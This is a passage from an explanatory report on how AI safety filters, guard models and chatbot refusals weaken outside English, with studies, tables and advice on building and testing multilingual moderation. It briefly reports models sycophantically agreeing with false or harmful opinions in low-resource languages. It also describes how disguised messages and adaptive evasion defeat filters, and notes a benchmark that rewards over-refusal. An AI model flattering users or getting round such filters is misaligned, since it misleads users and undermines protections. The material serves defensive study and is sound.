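The blocklist did nearly as badly in Arabic, where it flagged 4.3% of harmless texts and again caught no hate. Across the eleven languages, the list missed less hate where it flagged more harmless text (the rank correlation was −0.91, where −1 is a perfect trade-off). The number of matching words in each language therefore largely determined which error its speakers faced. Grammar may have reduced the number of matches, because HurtLex contains dictionary forms and the test matched whole words in every language except Mandarin. An Arabic prefix or a Polish case ending could prevent a listed word from matching.

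### Protection that weakens away from English

The small Qwen3Guard flagged 40% to 50% of harmless texts in every language except romanised Hindi. The share of implicit hate it missed varied much more, from 15% in English to 72% in romanised Hindi, with the other nine languages between 19% and 50%. The larger version missed 9% to 24% of implicit hate in every language except Arabic and romanised Hindi.

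In Arabic, the larger version missed more hateful texts than the small one (63% compared with 50%). It also flagged fewer harmless texts (29% compared with 43%), so it mainly flagged fewer texts of both kinds. A developer who saw only the lower false positive rate might mistake this for an improvement.

PolyGuard's errors followed a different pattern, with the highest false positive rate in Arabic (69.0%). It also missed 15.9% of implicit hate in Arabic, almost three times its miss rate in any other language except romanised Hindi. Sabadin's team presents this as one community getting both kinds of error. The evidence is stronger for the misses than for the over-flagging, because the team's analysis found that PolyGuard's false positive rates differed between languages no more than chance would produce.

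### One threshold for every language

The classifier's errors depended on calibration, or how well its scores matched the actual chance that a text was toxic. Its typical score for a harmless text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the same threshold of 0.5, it missed 54% of the implicit hate in French and flagged 58% of the harmless texts in Portuguese. Separate thresholds would make the errors more even between the two languages but wouldn't remove many of them, because the AUC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese.

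Perspective had a similar fault in German. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared its scores for 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with its scores for their English translations. The median score was 0.085 higher in German. At a threshold of 0.7, a platform would have removed ten times more of the tweets in German than in English.

Italian tweets scored about the same as their English translations, and German scores were still higher than English ones when the team translated Italian tweets into both languages. This suggests that the gap isn't caused by machine translation softening insults in the English versions. A handful of exact values also made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which points to a fault in the model. German is well-resourced, so plentiful data doesn't guarantee good calibration.

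Newer models have the problem too. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models trained to give a probability for each answer to a fixed question, such as whether a request is harmful. Outside English, their accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points, but their confidence fell by only 1.8. A confidence threshold that kept accepted answers 95% accurate in English gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, doubling the error rate. Toxicity judgements were among the tasks most affected. On texts translated by people, accuracy fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai.

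Labelled examples in each language can correct the threshold. With 50 per language, the accuracy of accepted answers returned to 93.7%, and with 500 it reached 94.9%. But a new threshold doesn't make a model better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so fewer answers are confident enough to be accepted. At 95% accuracy, the models could handle 85% of the English items but only 60% of the Tamil ones.

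In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests in 51 languages to three commercial decision models and accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.9. Even when a model understood a request in both English and another language, the English version passed more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 points. For a question about the time, one model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese.

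The two studies are compatible, because a model's confidence can fall outside English and still be too high for its accuracy. If the pattern in these requests also holds for harmful messages, a filter that blocks only at 0.9 confidence would let through more Swahili messages that it had correctly judged harmful. A common measure of calibration, which compares average confidence with accuracy, didn't reveal the gap for one of the three models. A service therefore can't rely on that measure alone to check whether its threshold works equally well in every language.

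### Does behaviour travel better than vocabulary?

Sabadin and colleagues argue that the five systems share a weakness because they judge harm by how a message looks. They would judge it by what the message does, such as asking a child to keep a secret, demanding money or cutting someone off from friends. People do these things in every language, though the words vary. The team cites research on 24 chat logs between convicted groomers and adults posing as children. Praise and small talk helped to build trust in those chats, and no blocklist could usefully contain those words.

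If the argument is right, a system that recognises what messages do should separate harmful texts from harmless look-alikes about as well as native speakers can, and its performance should vary less between languages. The experiment shows only that five existing systems fall short of native speakers. The team says it doesn't show that a system that recognises what messages do would work, because the necessary test sets for grooming, coercion and scams don't yet exist.

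That shortfall may have other causes. A guard model may understand Egyptian Arabic poorly. All three guard models were built to judge requests to an AI system under a broad safety policy, but the team used them to moderate hate speech, so a model that flags a quoted hateful sentence may be correct under its own policy. The hateful and harmless texts also aren't matched pairs, so they differ in more than their purpose.

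The tests are synthetic, and the roughly 140 hateful texts in each language come from only about 20 templates, so a model that fails on one template can get several texts wrong. The suites have also been public for years, so the learned models' training data may include some of the cases, which would inflate their scores.

The authors also have a financial interest in the argument. Sabadin founded Tuteliq, Harding co-founded it and Kingston advises it. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *New partnership aims to boost early detection of online grooming*, Harding says that Tuteliq's technology analyses "how conversations evolve over time" instead of scanning single messages. The authors disclose their roles and tested no Tuteliq product. They also released their code and results, so other researchers can check the error rates, but the claim that behavioural systems would do better needs independent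 evidence.

Some existing evidence suggests the opposite. Bokaei and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers in one language and tested them in others. From reading examples, they found that the classifiers transferred best to explicit hate and worst to hate that depended on local culture or history. A classifier trained on Spanish recognised openly hateful Chinese posts but struggled with one that used a story about a Tang dynasty emperor to belittle women. A classifier trained on Korean did better on such posts. A classifier trained on Urdu often missed Bengali sarcasm that one trained on Bengali caught.

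These findings count against the idea that meaning always transfers between languages better than words do, but they don't settle the question, because they come from reading selected examples and the classifiers learned to recognise hate, not specific behaviours. Some examples fit both views. A classifier trained on Persian caught a French message that combined a death wish with a racial insult, and either the hostile vocabulary or the death wish could explain that. Recognising a request for secrecy also takes much less historical knowledge than understanding a joke about an emperor, so the idea is more plausible for grooming and scams than for hate speech.

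People's judgements seem to vary more for some harms than others. *XDecideBench* (2026) compares grades that native speakers gave to versions of the same texts in English and 37 other language varieties. The toxicity grade matched the English one in only 46% of pairs, and annotators in the other varieties gave lower grades on average. Agreement was 66% for insults, 86% for violence and 98% for self-harm. This fits the idea that concrete harms are easier to define across cultures than rudeness is. But the comparison makes agreement on concrete harms look stronger than it is, because toxicity had five possible grades and the others three, and because annotators can easily agree about self-harm if few of the texts mention it.

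A behavioural filter would also have to process more private conversation, since a single message often doesn't reveal what the sender is doing, and it would still need to understand the language. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks. Their results in Arabic and romanised Hindi suggest the language problem could be serious, because a model that can barely separate hate from harmless text in those languages may also fail to recognise a request for secrecy.

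## How far, and why, does the safety of AI systems vary by language?

An AI system's safeguards include filters and the model's own refusals of harmful requests. Both can get worse outside English, but not necessarily together. For example, a model may reliably refuse harmful requests in Thai while the filter in front of it detects few of them.

In 2023 and 2024, several studies found that chatbots complied with harmful requests more often in low-resource languages, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, than in English. Many researchers came to expect safeguards to weaken mainly in languages with little training text. Those studies measured refusals, and a much larger study from May 2026 supports their finding for some models and contradicts it for others.

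### Refusals in ten languages

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten answers from each configuration to every request in every language. GPT-5.2 judged which of the 1.9 million responses were safe.

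| Family | Configurations | Unsafe responses | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. Some of these configurations share a model, and a model tends to behave similarly at different settings, so the 22 results aren't independent. When the team kept one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models.

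Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. DeepSeek's rates were so low that they probably differ little between languages. GPT models were consistent with earlier findings and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

The team repeated the test with a second set of requests. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. Whether a model is least safe in English therefore depends partly on what people ask it.

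A model could also look safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request. The team checked Grok's answers for signs of this, such as statements that it couldn't read the language, and found them in only 2.2% of answers. After correcting for these, Grok's unsafe rate was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in the low-resource languages. The check may have missed cases where Grok misunderstood the request but answered confidently.

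These were mostly small, fast models, and newer ones have replaced many of them. The study also left out models that people download and run themselves, where the differences can be much larger. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 harmful requests in English, 31 in Vietnamese, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. Plenty of Japanese text is available for training, so scarce text can't be the whole explanation. The guard model Qwen3Guard classified the answers as safe or unsafe, so the figures also depend on how well it detects harm in each language.

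### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe answer in Swahili has several possible causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to refuse in any language, or something may go wrong in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board uses it to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty together, so that it can compare students who sat different papers. Here the AI models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a correct one. The formula is

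P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. In the first bracket, which describes the model, θ is its general safety and δ is how much safer or less safe it is in a particular language. In the second bracket, which describes the request, β is how hard the request is to refuse in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this particular request. The parameter α measures how sharply the request separates safe models from unsafe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

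Suppose α is 2, θ is 1 and β is 0 (all the numbers in the table are invented).

| What the formula adds | Value | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the request in English | θ − β = 1 | 88% |
| Swahili makes every request harder | γ = 0.3 | 80% |
| This model is weaker in Swahili | δ = −0.2 | 73% |
| This request is harder in Swahili | τ = 0.5 | 50% |

The data alone can't determine these values. If γ for Swahili rose by 0.1 and τ fell by 0.1 for every Swahili request, the predictions would stay the same. The team therefore chose the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other requests, they assumed that most values of τ were near zero unless the data clearly showed otherwise. γ and δ can offset each other in a similar way, so separating "Swahili is hard" from "models are weaker in Swahili" also depends partly on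 assumptions.

The request mattered a great deal. The team hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The full formula had an AUC of 0.94, which fell to 0.89 without τ. Predicting from the language's average alone gave an AUC of 0.53, hardly better than guessing. Knowing that someone wrote in Bengali therefore barely helps predict whether a response will be safe, unless you also know the model and the request.

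Low-resource languages still had a larger share of requests that were harder than in English, after allowing for each language's general effect. The share was 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another, so testing each request only once in those languages could easily give the wrong impression.

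### What mistranslation explains

If a translator garbles a harmful request, the model's response is little evidence of its safety in that language. Native speakers rated 945 of the translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found problems in 106 of them (11%). One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car".

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and its effect was concentrated in a few extreme cases. The 50 requests with the most extreme values included six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. Correcting the translations would therefore remove some of the most striking gaps between languages but leave most of the variation.

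The native speakers also examined 30 requests with extreme values but perfect translations. In 12 of them, they saw a cultural mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI, or a request that seemed less threatening in their language. Culture is therefore a plausible cause, but 30 hand-picked requests can't show how common it is.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, including one about preventing criminals from using the writer's credit card. The scoring counts refusing even these requests as safe, so it rewards a model that refuses too much.

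### How guard models learn many languages

Developers of guard models start with labelled examples that are mostly in English and use machine translation to produce the rest. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe how they built a guard model for 17 languages. They used several language models to label the kinds of harm in an English collection of requests and AI responses, then translated the texts into the other 16 languages and kept the English labels. This produced 1.47 million examples, and they added another 430,000 from real conversations between people and chatbots.

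The team had people check 50 examples per language. The translations averaged 81 out of 100, and the majority judgment of whether a text was harmful nearly always stayed the same after translation. Individual annotators agreed with one another much less (an alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), so many of the labels were debatable even in English.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. Their guard model builds on XLM-RoBERTa, like the toxicity classifier in the eleven-language comparison. They translated the same harmful requests into all 100 languages, averaged the model's embeddings for each language and used the averages to cluster the languages into eight groups. From each group they picked one or two languages with plenty of data, such as Hindi and Tamil, and trained the guard model on examples translated into them. They expected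 the other languages in each group to benefit because XLM-RoBERTa represents languages in the same group similarly.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) claims the broadest coverage, at 119 languages and dialects, but reports that 94% of the 1.19 million training examples are in 13 languages. For most of the 119, Qwen3Guard relies on what the underlying Qwen3 language model had already learned.

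| Guard model | Languages claimed | Languages in the safety training data | Languages with published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | All 17, mostly as averages |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | 17 separately, others in averages |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 make up 94% of the data | 10 separately, 30 to 38 in averages |

At least 71 of Qwen3Guard's 119 languages therefore have no published result. The model may work well in some of them, but the report doesn't show which.

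### Detection scores by language

The next table gives F1 scores for the largest Qwen3Guard model on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic requests. The last two columns depend on how a service treats the verdict "Controversial".

| Language | Share of training data | F1 if "Controversial" counts as unsafe | F1 if it counts as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.9% | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Chinese | 26.6% | 90.6 | 62.4 |
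| Korean | 9.9% | 86.2 | 54.9 |
| Indonesian | 5.4% | 75.3 | 54.9 |
| Russian | 5.4% | 91.9 | 68.0 |
| Japanese | 4.8% | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 4.7% | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| French | 3.0% | 90.8 | 68.9 |
| Average of 30 others | Varies | 83.9 | 43.9 |

The 30 other languages averaged 8 points below English with the stricter setting and 31 points below with the looser one. A service that chose the looser setting after testing only in English would detect far less in Arabic than it expected. But the stricter setting flags more harmless text, as the eleven-language comparison showed.

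The amount of safety data doesn't explain the ranking. Indonesian has almost twice French's share of that data but scored 15 points lower. PolyGuard also did poorly on the Indonesian requests, so this part of the test may be unusually hard or labelled to different standards.

CREST's scores look even more uniform. The larger version averaged an F1 of 86.3 in English. In four languages absent from its safety training data, it averaged 86.3 (Javanese), 83.9 (Hausa), 83.7 (Pashto) and 82.6 (Icelandic). If these scores held for real messages, training on 13 languages would almost be enough to cover 100. But Bansal and Mishra machine-translated the non-English training data and tests, so the tests measure how well CREST recognises English harms in translated prose, which is easier than recognising what a Hausa speaker would write.

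### What translated tests hide

PolyGuard's results on other collections suggest how much easier translated tests may be. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 87 for harmful requests on its own translated test, averaged over all 17 of its languages, which include Thai. It caught only 46% of a collection of toxic Thai tweets, compared with 84% in a Portuguese collection and 85% in an English one. Translation can't explain the whole gap in Thai, because tweets also differ from requests to a chatbot. Still, a service relying only on the average of 87 would not expect the model to miss more than half of the toxic Thai tweets.

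Bansal and Mishra ran a closer comparison with IndicSafe, a set of texts in Indian languages with labels that reflect local norms. The larger CREST model had an F1 of 81.8 on the original texts and 84.9 on their English translations, so the language itself lowered the score by about three points. On another set of culturally specific texts, its F1 was only 56.8. A guard model built solely for English scored 67.4 on those texts, so language was probably not the main obstacle. CREST's low score seems to reflect a lack of knowledge about the cultures involved.

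Having native speakers edit the translations removes some of these problems. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) adapted the English HateCheck suite to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Language models translated 655 sentence templates, and two translators per language rewrote whatever sounded wrong. Local experts chose the target groups and common slurs. Three native speakers then checked the cases, and the team kept only the 13,579 on which all three agreed.

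OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 of 89.0 in Indonesian, 87.6 in Vietnamese, 82.6 in Tagalog and 80.2 in Thai. Weaker models varied more. The models handled open threats and slurs well but often flagged people who negated hateful statements or quoted them to condemn them. English filters make the same mistakes, which suggests that some of these failures have little to do with the language.

The cases still began as English sentences, so they can't include kinds of insult that have no English counterpart. The translators also generally avoided mixing languages, although people in the region often mix them.

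Collecting posts from real users avoids both limits. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of tweets in 15 African languages, which native speakers labelled as hateful, abusive or neutral. Search terms from those communities turned up words that a translator was unlikely to include. For example, "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so identifying a message as Hausa isn't enough for a filter to determine which meaning applies.

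The table compares a model trained on tweets in all 15 languages with GPT-4o, which received either no labelled examples or 20.

| Language | Training tweets | Trained model, F1 | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 14,760 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 84.6 |
| Igbo | 3,419 | 89.9 | 68.8 | 80.8 |
| Zulu | 2,940 | 86.8 | 54.5 | 71.4 |
| Twi | 2,564 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 75.9 |
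| Tigrinya | 3,547 | 77.6 | 45.8 | 59.6 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 7,416 | 69.2 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Algerian Arabic | 716 | 63.3 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Scores vary by nearly 30 points between languages, much more than the four points between the best and worst of CREST's unseen languages. Part of the variation comes from the tweets, because both the mix of hateful and neutral posts and the difficulty of the cases differ by language. More data doesn't always help, since Nigerian Pidgin had more than twice as many training tweets as Igbo but scored 21 points lower. Pidgin's vocabulary comes mostly from English, so similarity to English didn't help much either.

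A model can also score well overall but fail to detect hate. In Yoruba the trained model's overall F1 was 74.3, but in a breakdown of one run its F1 for hateful tweets was 11.8. The collection contained 150 hateful tweets, too few for the model to learn from. GPT-4o reached 53.0 on the same class. A service that used the trained model in Yoruba would miss most hateful tweets, although it would catch most ordinary abuse.

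### Which causes have researchers isolated?

Researchers have most clearly isolated the effect of the safety data's language, though only for detection. Bansal and Mishra trained the same model on examples in different languages and tested it on 15 Indian languages. It averaged an F1 of 85.6 after training in Hindi, 84.8 after Kannada and 78.0 after Sindhi. Training in the target language was barely better than training in Hindi on Assamese (84.7 against 83.9), and slightly worse on Sindhi. Training in Hindi scored 3.6 points higher than training in Chinese on Indian languages, but only 0.8 points lower on East and Southeast Asian ones. Training data in a related language can therefore substitute for data in the target language, at least on translated tests.

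Translated training data had a less obvious effect. Kumar and colleagues trained PolyGuard on translations alone, on real conversations alone, and on both. On the translated test, the translation-only version had an F1 of 85 and the conversation-only version 65. On other multilingual tests, both scored close to 75, even though the conversation-only version had less than a third as many training examples. Real conversations seem to be more useful per example, but they also cover different harms, so the experiment doesn't isolate translation as the cause. Removing the worst translations from the training data made no consistent difference. *PL-Guard* (2025), a safety benchmark for Polish, notes that PolyGuard depends heavily on machine translation.

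The effect of mixing languages in one message is easy to isolate because researchers can rewrite the same request in mixed form. On one set, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94 in English to 89 when the requests mixed several languages. An older guard model, MD-Judge, fell from 91 to 50, while Llama Guard 3 stayed at 80, so the effect depends on the guard model. On another set, PolyGuard scored 88 in English, 85 on mixed text and 83 on full translations, so the remaining English words may have helped. These results don't measure the effect of romanised spelling or deliberate disguise, which are common in real mixed text.

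The evidence on tokenisation is weaker. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, studied whether six open models agree with users who express false or harmful opinions. They gave each model two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one declining or disagreeing, and measured which the model assigned the higher probability. All six favoured the agreeing reply 11 to 36 points more often in languages such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese than in high-resource languages. Agreement was also more common in languages whose words the tokeniser splits into more pieces.

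Shah and colleagues call this splitting a driver of the failures, but they found only a correlation. Languages that tokenisers split badly usually also have little training text, which could also cause the failures. The measurement may contribute to the correlation too, because it averages probability over the pieces of each reply, and splitting a word changes that average. An earlier experiment compared 14 models that differed only in their tokenisers, but it tested general knowledge, not safety.

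These studies also haven't isolated the effect of the amount of pretraining text, the general text a model is trained on before its safety training. Two of the six models in the sycophancy study, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, did about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Their developers had concentrated on low-resource languages, but had changed the tokeniser and the later training as well as the text. The gap between languages was about the same for harmless and dangerous topics, so the models may be losing a general ability to disagree rather than a specific safety skill.

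Some evidence suggests that missing text isn't the full explanation. In the African tests, after training on labelled tweets, a model whose earlier training text included no Tigrinya or Twi scored within two points of one whose text did. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* reports that changing some of Llama 3.2 1B's weights, without further training, cut its unsafe answers in Indonesian from 104 to 38. Its original training must already have given it enough Indonesian to refuse. In Bengali the number fell only from 179 to 144, and in Hebrew it rose from 109 to 115, so in other languages the model may lack something that this method can't supply.

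Unfamiliarity with local terms and context is the most intuitive explanation for these differences, but it has had the fewest controlled tests. GPT-4o's F1 in Twi rose by 23 points when Muhammad and colleagues gave it 20 labelled examples, with the model and test unchanged. The examples may have taught it local insults, but they also showed where the annotators drew the line between abuse and hate. Giving the model a glossary of local terms, without labelled tweets, would separate these two effects. Benchmarks built around local policies, such as *UbuntuGuard* (2026) for African languages, could help test whether a filter fails because it doesn't know a word or because it applies a rule from elsewhere.

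## How should a service that works in many languages build and test its filters?

Each kind of filter has weaknesses that another kind partly makes up for, so services combine them. X's *TERREG Report 2025*, which covers terrorist content, describes a combination of machine learning models, fixed rules and large language models. A multilingual service also has to check that its combination works in each language.

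### Six layers

The service should normalise each message first, because every later layer works better on standard spelling. The rules have to suit the script, since a rule that undoes English disguises can garble romanised Arabic. The service should also keep the original text and pass both versions to the later layers. GPT-4o caught more disguised Chinese comments when it had the characters as well as the pinyin.

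A short blocklist comes next, containing strings that are harmful in almost any context, such as known scam links. X's *DSA Transparency Report* says that X uses keywords and other simple patterns to respond quickly to new kinds of violation, and that people may review the matches before X acts.

A fast classifier then decides the clear cases and sends the rest to a slower language model, which can make better use of context. To catch some of the disguised abuse that the classifier passes with high confidence, the service can also send the language model any message that normalisation changed heavily and a small random sample of passed messages. If people label part of the random sample, the service can estimate how much harm the classifier misses in each language.

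Conversation-level review is for harm that can't be seen in any single message, such as a phone number split over three lines or a gradual attempt to isolate a child. It should cover fewer messages than the other checks because it needs more private data.

The last layer is people who speak the language. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that platforms send these people uncertain cases in poorly served languages instead of acting automatically. They also warn platforms not to assume that nothing harmful happened in such a language because the filter flagged nothing.

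Many platforms would struggle to follow this advice. X lists English as the primary language of 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators, and Italian and Bulgarian as the primary language of one each. Even counting secondary languages, X lists moderators for only 12 of the EU's 24 official languages. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which compares Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, also points to limited capacity in smaller languages.

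### What the layers cost

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen measured accuracy, speed and cost on English chat from the game Dota 2.

| Filter | F1 | Time per message | Cost per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on embeddings | 0.74 | 35 ms | $0.50 |
| DistilBERT, trained on game chat | 0.94 | 100 ms | $5 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 0.72 | 713 ms | $1,400 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.87 | 1,100 ms | About $1,400 |

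DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, did best, but it had the advantage of training on 2,613 messages from the same chat, whereas the simple classifier had trained on Wikipedia comments. The GPT models are old, and the team tested them on only 100 messages. The cost figures are rough, since OpenAI charged very different prices for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result still suggests that a few thousand labelled local messages can help more than a larger model. Muhammad and colleagues found the same for most of the African languages they tested.

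Suppose a service handles a million messages a day. Checking them all with GPT-4 would cost $1,400. If DistilBERT checks them all and GPT-4 rechecks the 5% it is unsure about, the cost is

$5 + 0.05 × $1,400 = $75

The average delay is 155 milliseconds (100 + 0.05 × 1,100), though a message that goes to GPT-4 takes 1.2 seconds. At Roblox's volume of 6.1 billion messages a day, the layered system would cost about $460,000 a day and GPT-4 alone about $8.5 million.

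The cost depends mostly on how often the classifier is unsure. If it is unsure about 20% of messages in a language it handles poorly, the cost per million rises to $285, nearly four times as much. Human review can easily cost more than the computing. If people check 1% of the messages, at ten seconds each, they need about 28 hours a day, or $560 at $20 an hour. (The shares, the checking time and the wage are invented.)

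Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen estimate from the simple classifier's 80.8% accuracy that it would settle about 80,000 of every 100,000 messages. But accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right, not the share that are confident enough to act on. A service has to measure how many verdicts are that confident on its own messages, separately for each language.

### Translation, one model or many?

Translating everything into English lets a service use English filters, which are usually the best. This can work well on ordinary text. In Bansal and Mishra's tests, a guard model did slightly better on Indian texts after translation.

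Disguised text is likely to cause more trouble, because the translator has to decode it before the filter receives it. If a Chinese insult relies on sound-alikes, a translator would probably render the literal meaning and lose the sounds that carry the insult. Translation can also remove local meanings, such as the insulting sense of "aboki". In text that mixes languages, the translator first has to identify each word's language. These are predictions, since Bansal and Mishra's comparison didn't use disguised text.

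A single multilingual model avoids translation and can read a mixed-language message as a whole. Multilingual training also helped Huertas-García and colleagues detect camouflaged words. But mixing languages reduces MD-Judge's performance far more than PolyGuard's, so a service has to test the model it plans to use. The main risk is that a good average score hides a language in which the model barely works. In the eleven-language comparison, the guard models barely worked in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

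A separate model for each language can learn local slang, spelling and grammar. In the study by Bokaei and colleagues, a Korean-only model did better on Korean than a model trained on 14 languages, though a Turkish-only model did slightly worse on Turkish. Each model also needs its own labelled data, including examples of disguised text, and the service has to choose a model for each message. A romanised or mixed-language message may go to the wrong one, and a sender may be able to influence the choice by adding words from another language.

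Setting a separate threshold for each language takes much less work. Du and colleagues needed only 50 labelled examples per language to recover most of the lost accuracy. But a new threshold doesn't make a weak model better at telling harmful text from harmless text. A threshold chosen on ordinary text will also probably be too high for disguised text, as it was for BERT in Kurita and colleagues' tests.

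For most services, the best start is probably one multilingual model with a separate threshold for each language. A separate model makes sense for a language where the shared one does badly and there is enough data in that language to train a better one. For messages that are hard to classify, the service could check a translation alongside the original.

### Measuring a gap between languages

Comparing languages by subtracting the lowest error rate from the highest produces a gap even if the filter works equally well in all of them.

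Suppose the true error rate is 10% in each of ten languages, and the service tests 100 cases per language. Chance alone will move each measured rate up or down. The typical size of this movement, the standard error, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The highest and lowest of ten such measurements differ by about 3.1 standard errors on average, so the expected gap is about 9.2 points. This gap matches the simulations by Sabadin and colleagues, who also varied the number of languages and cases.

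| Cases per language | 2 languages | 10 languages | 20 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 points | 9.2 points | 11.1 points |
| 400 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 800 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Quadrupling the number of test cases per language only halves the gap expected by chance between the highest and lowest scores, and testing more languages widens it. Small tests will therefore rank some language last even if the filter serves its speakers no worse than others.

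A permutation test checks whether the observed gap is larger than chance would produce. The tester pools all the results, each marked right or wrong, and randomly reassigns them to the languages, keeping the number of cases in each language the same. Each shuffle produces a gap that could occur if language made no difference. After several thousand shuffles, the average gap is the gap expected by chance, and the p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

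For the larger Qwen3Guard, the gap in missed implicit hate was 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance (p < 0.001). Its gap in harmless texts flagged was 11.2 points, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance. The expected gaps are large partly because many cases came from the same sentence templates, so the team shuffled whole templates. For implicit hate, the gap expected by chance was about 1.7 times as large as it would be with independent cases.

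The more familiar bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test cases to estimate a range for the gap, works badly here. In simulations, its 95% ranges never included zero when the true gap was zero, and included a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

If the usual error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting a language with a 20% error rate, and about 800 to detect one with a 15% error rate. Harmful and harmless texts each need this many cases, so a service with 40 languages needs at least 16,000 cases to detect the larger gap. If 1% of messages are harmful, people have to label about 20,000 random messages in each language to find 200 harmful ones. Most services will have to search for likely examples or ask native speakers to write them, which makes the test less like live traffic.

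A service should report the miss rate and the false positive rate for each language, because lowering one rate can raise the other. If a platform raises its Arabic threshold after complaints about over-flagging, the complaints will probably fall even if more abuse gets through. Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that it had raised thresholds and added reviews to reduce wrongful removals. It found the prevalence of violating content largely unchanged, although bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which it attributed to a spike in March. Overall figures like these can't rule out a much larger rise in a language with few users.

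### Repeated tests against people who adapt

A service should run an adaptive test in every major language before each filter change and on a regular schedule. The test should allow the feedback and number of attempts that a real user might have. A rewrite should count only if native speakers who haven't seen the original understand it.

A service comparing two versions of a filter needs to use the same person or model to rewrite the test messages for both, because the choice of rewriter made a large difference in EvoHarmBench. Comparing languages is harder, because a model that writes clumsy Swahili could make a weak Swahili filter look strong. Native speakers should therefore write at least some of the evasion attempts.

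The test texts also go out of date as people invent new disguises. If a service replaces them all at once, it can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the filter or the texts. It can avoid this by keeping the old set and running the old and new versions of the filter on both sets.

| | Last year's texts | This year's texts |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter catches | 90% | 70% |
| New filter catches | 82% | 88% |

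In this invented example, the new filter is better at catching current disguises but worse at catching older ones, which people may still use. Developers should also keep part of each set out of the training data, because otherwise the filter may memorize the examples it is tested on.

### How much should a blocked user find out?

Detailed feedback, like the hash marks on Roblox, shows an evader what to change, but honest users need an explanation. Without one, someone whose Turkish message accidentally matches a filter may not know what to change, and may give up or start disguising ordinary words.

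Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) generally requires a platform that restricts content to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation. The article doesn't explicitly require the platform to reveal the matching word or the classifier's score.

A reasonable compromise is to tell blocked users, in their language, which rule the filter applied, and to offer an appeal to a person who can point to the exact problem. The service could show more detail after a first block and less after a rapid series of attempts. Showing less detail slows down persistent evaders, but it also hurts honest users who try several times to fix a false alarm, and they will be most common in the languages where the filter over-flags most. A service could measure both effects by showing randomly chosen users different amounts of detail, then comparing successful evasions, appeals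 and abandoned messages by language.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

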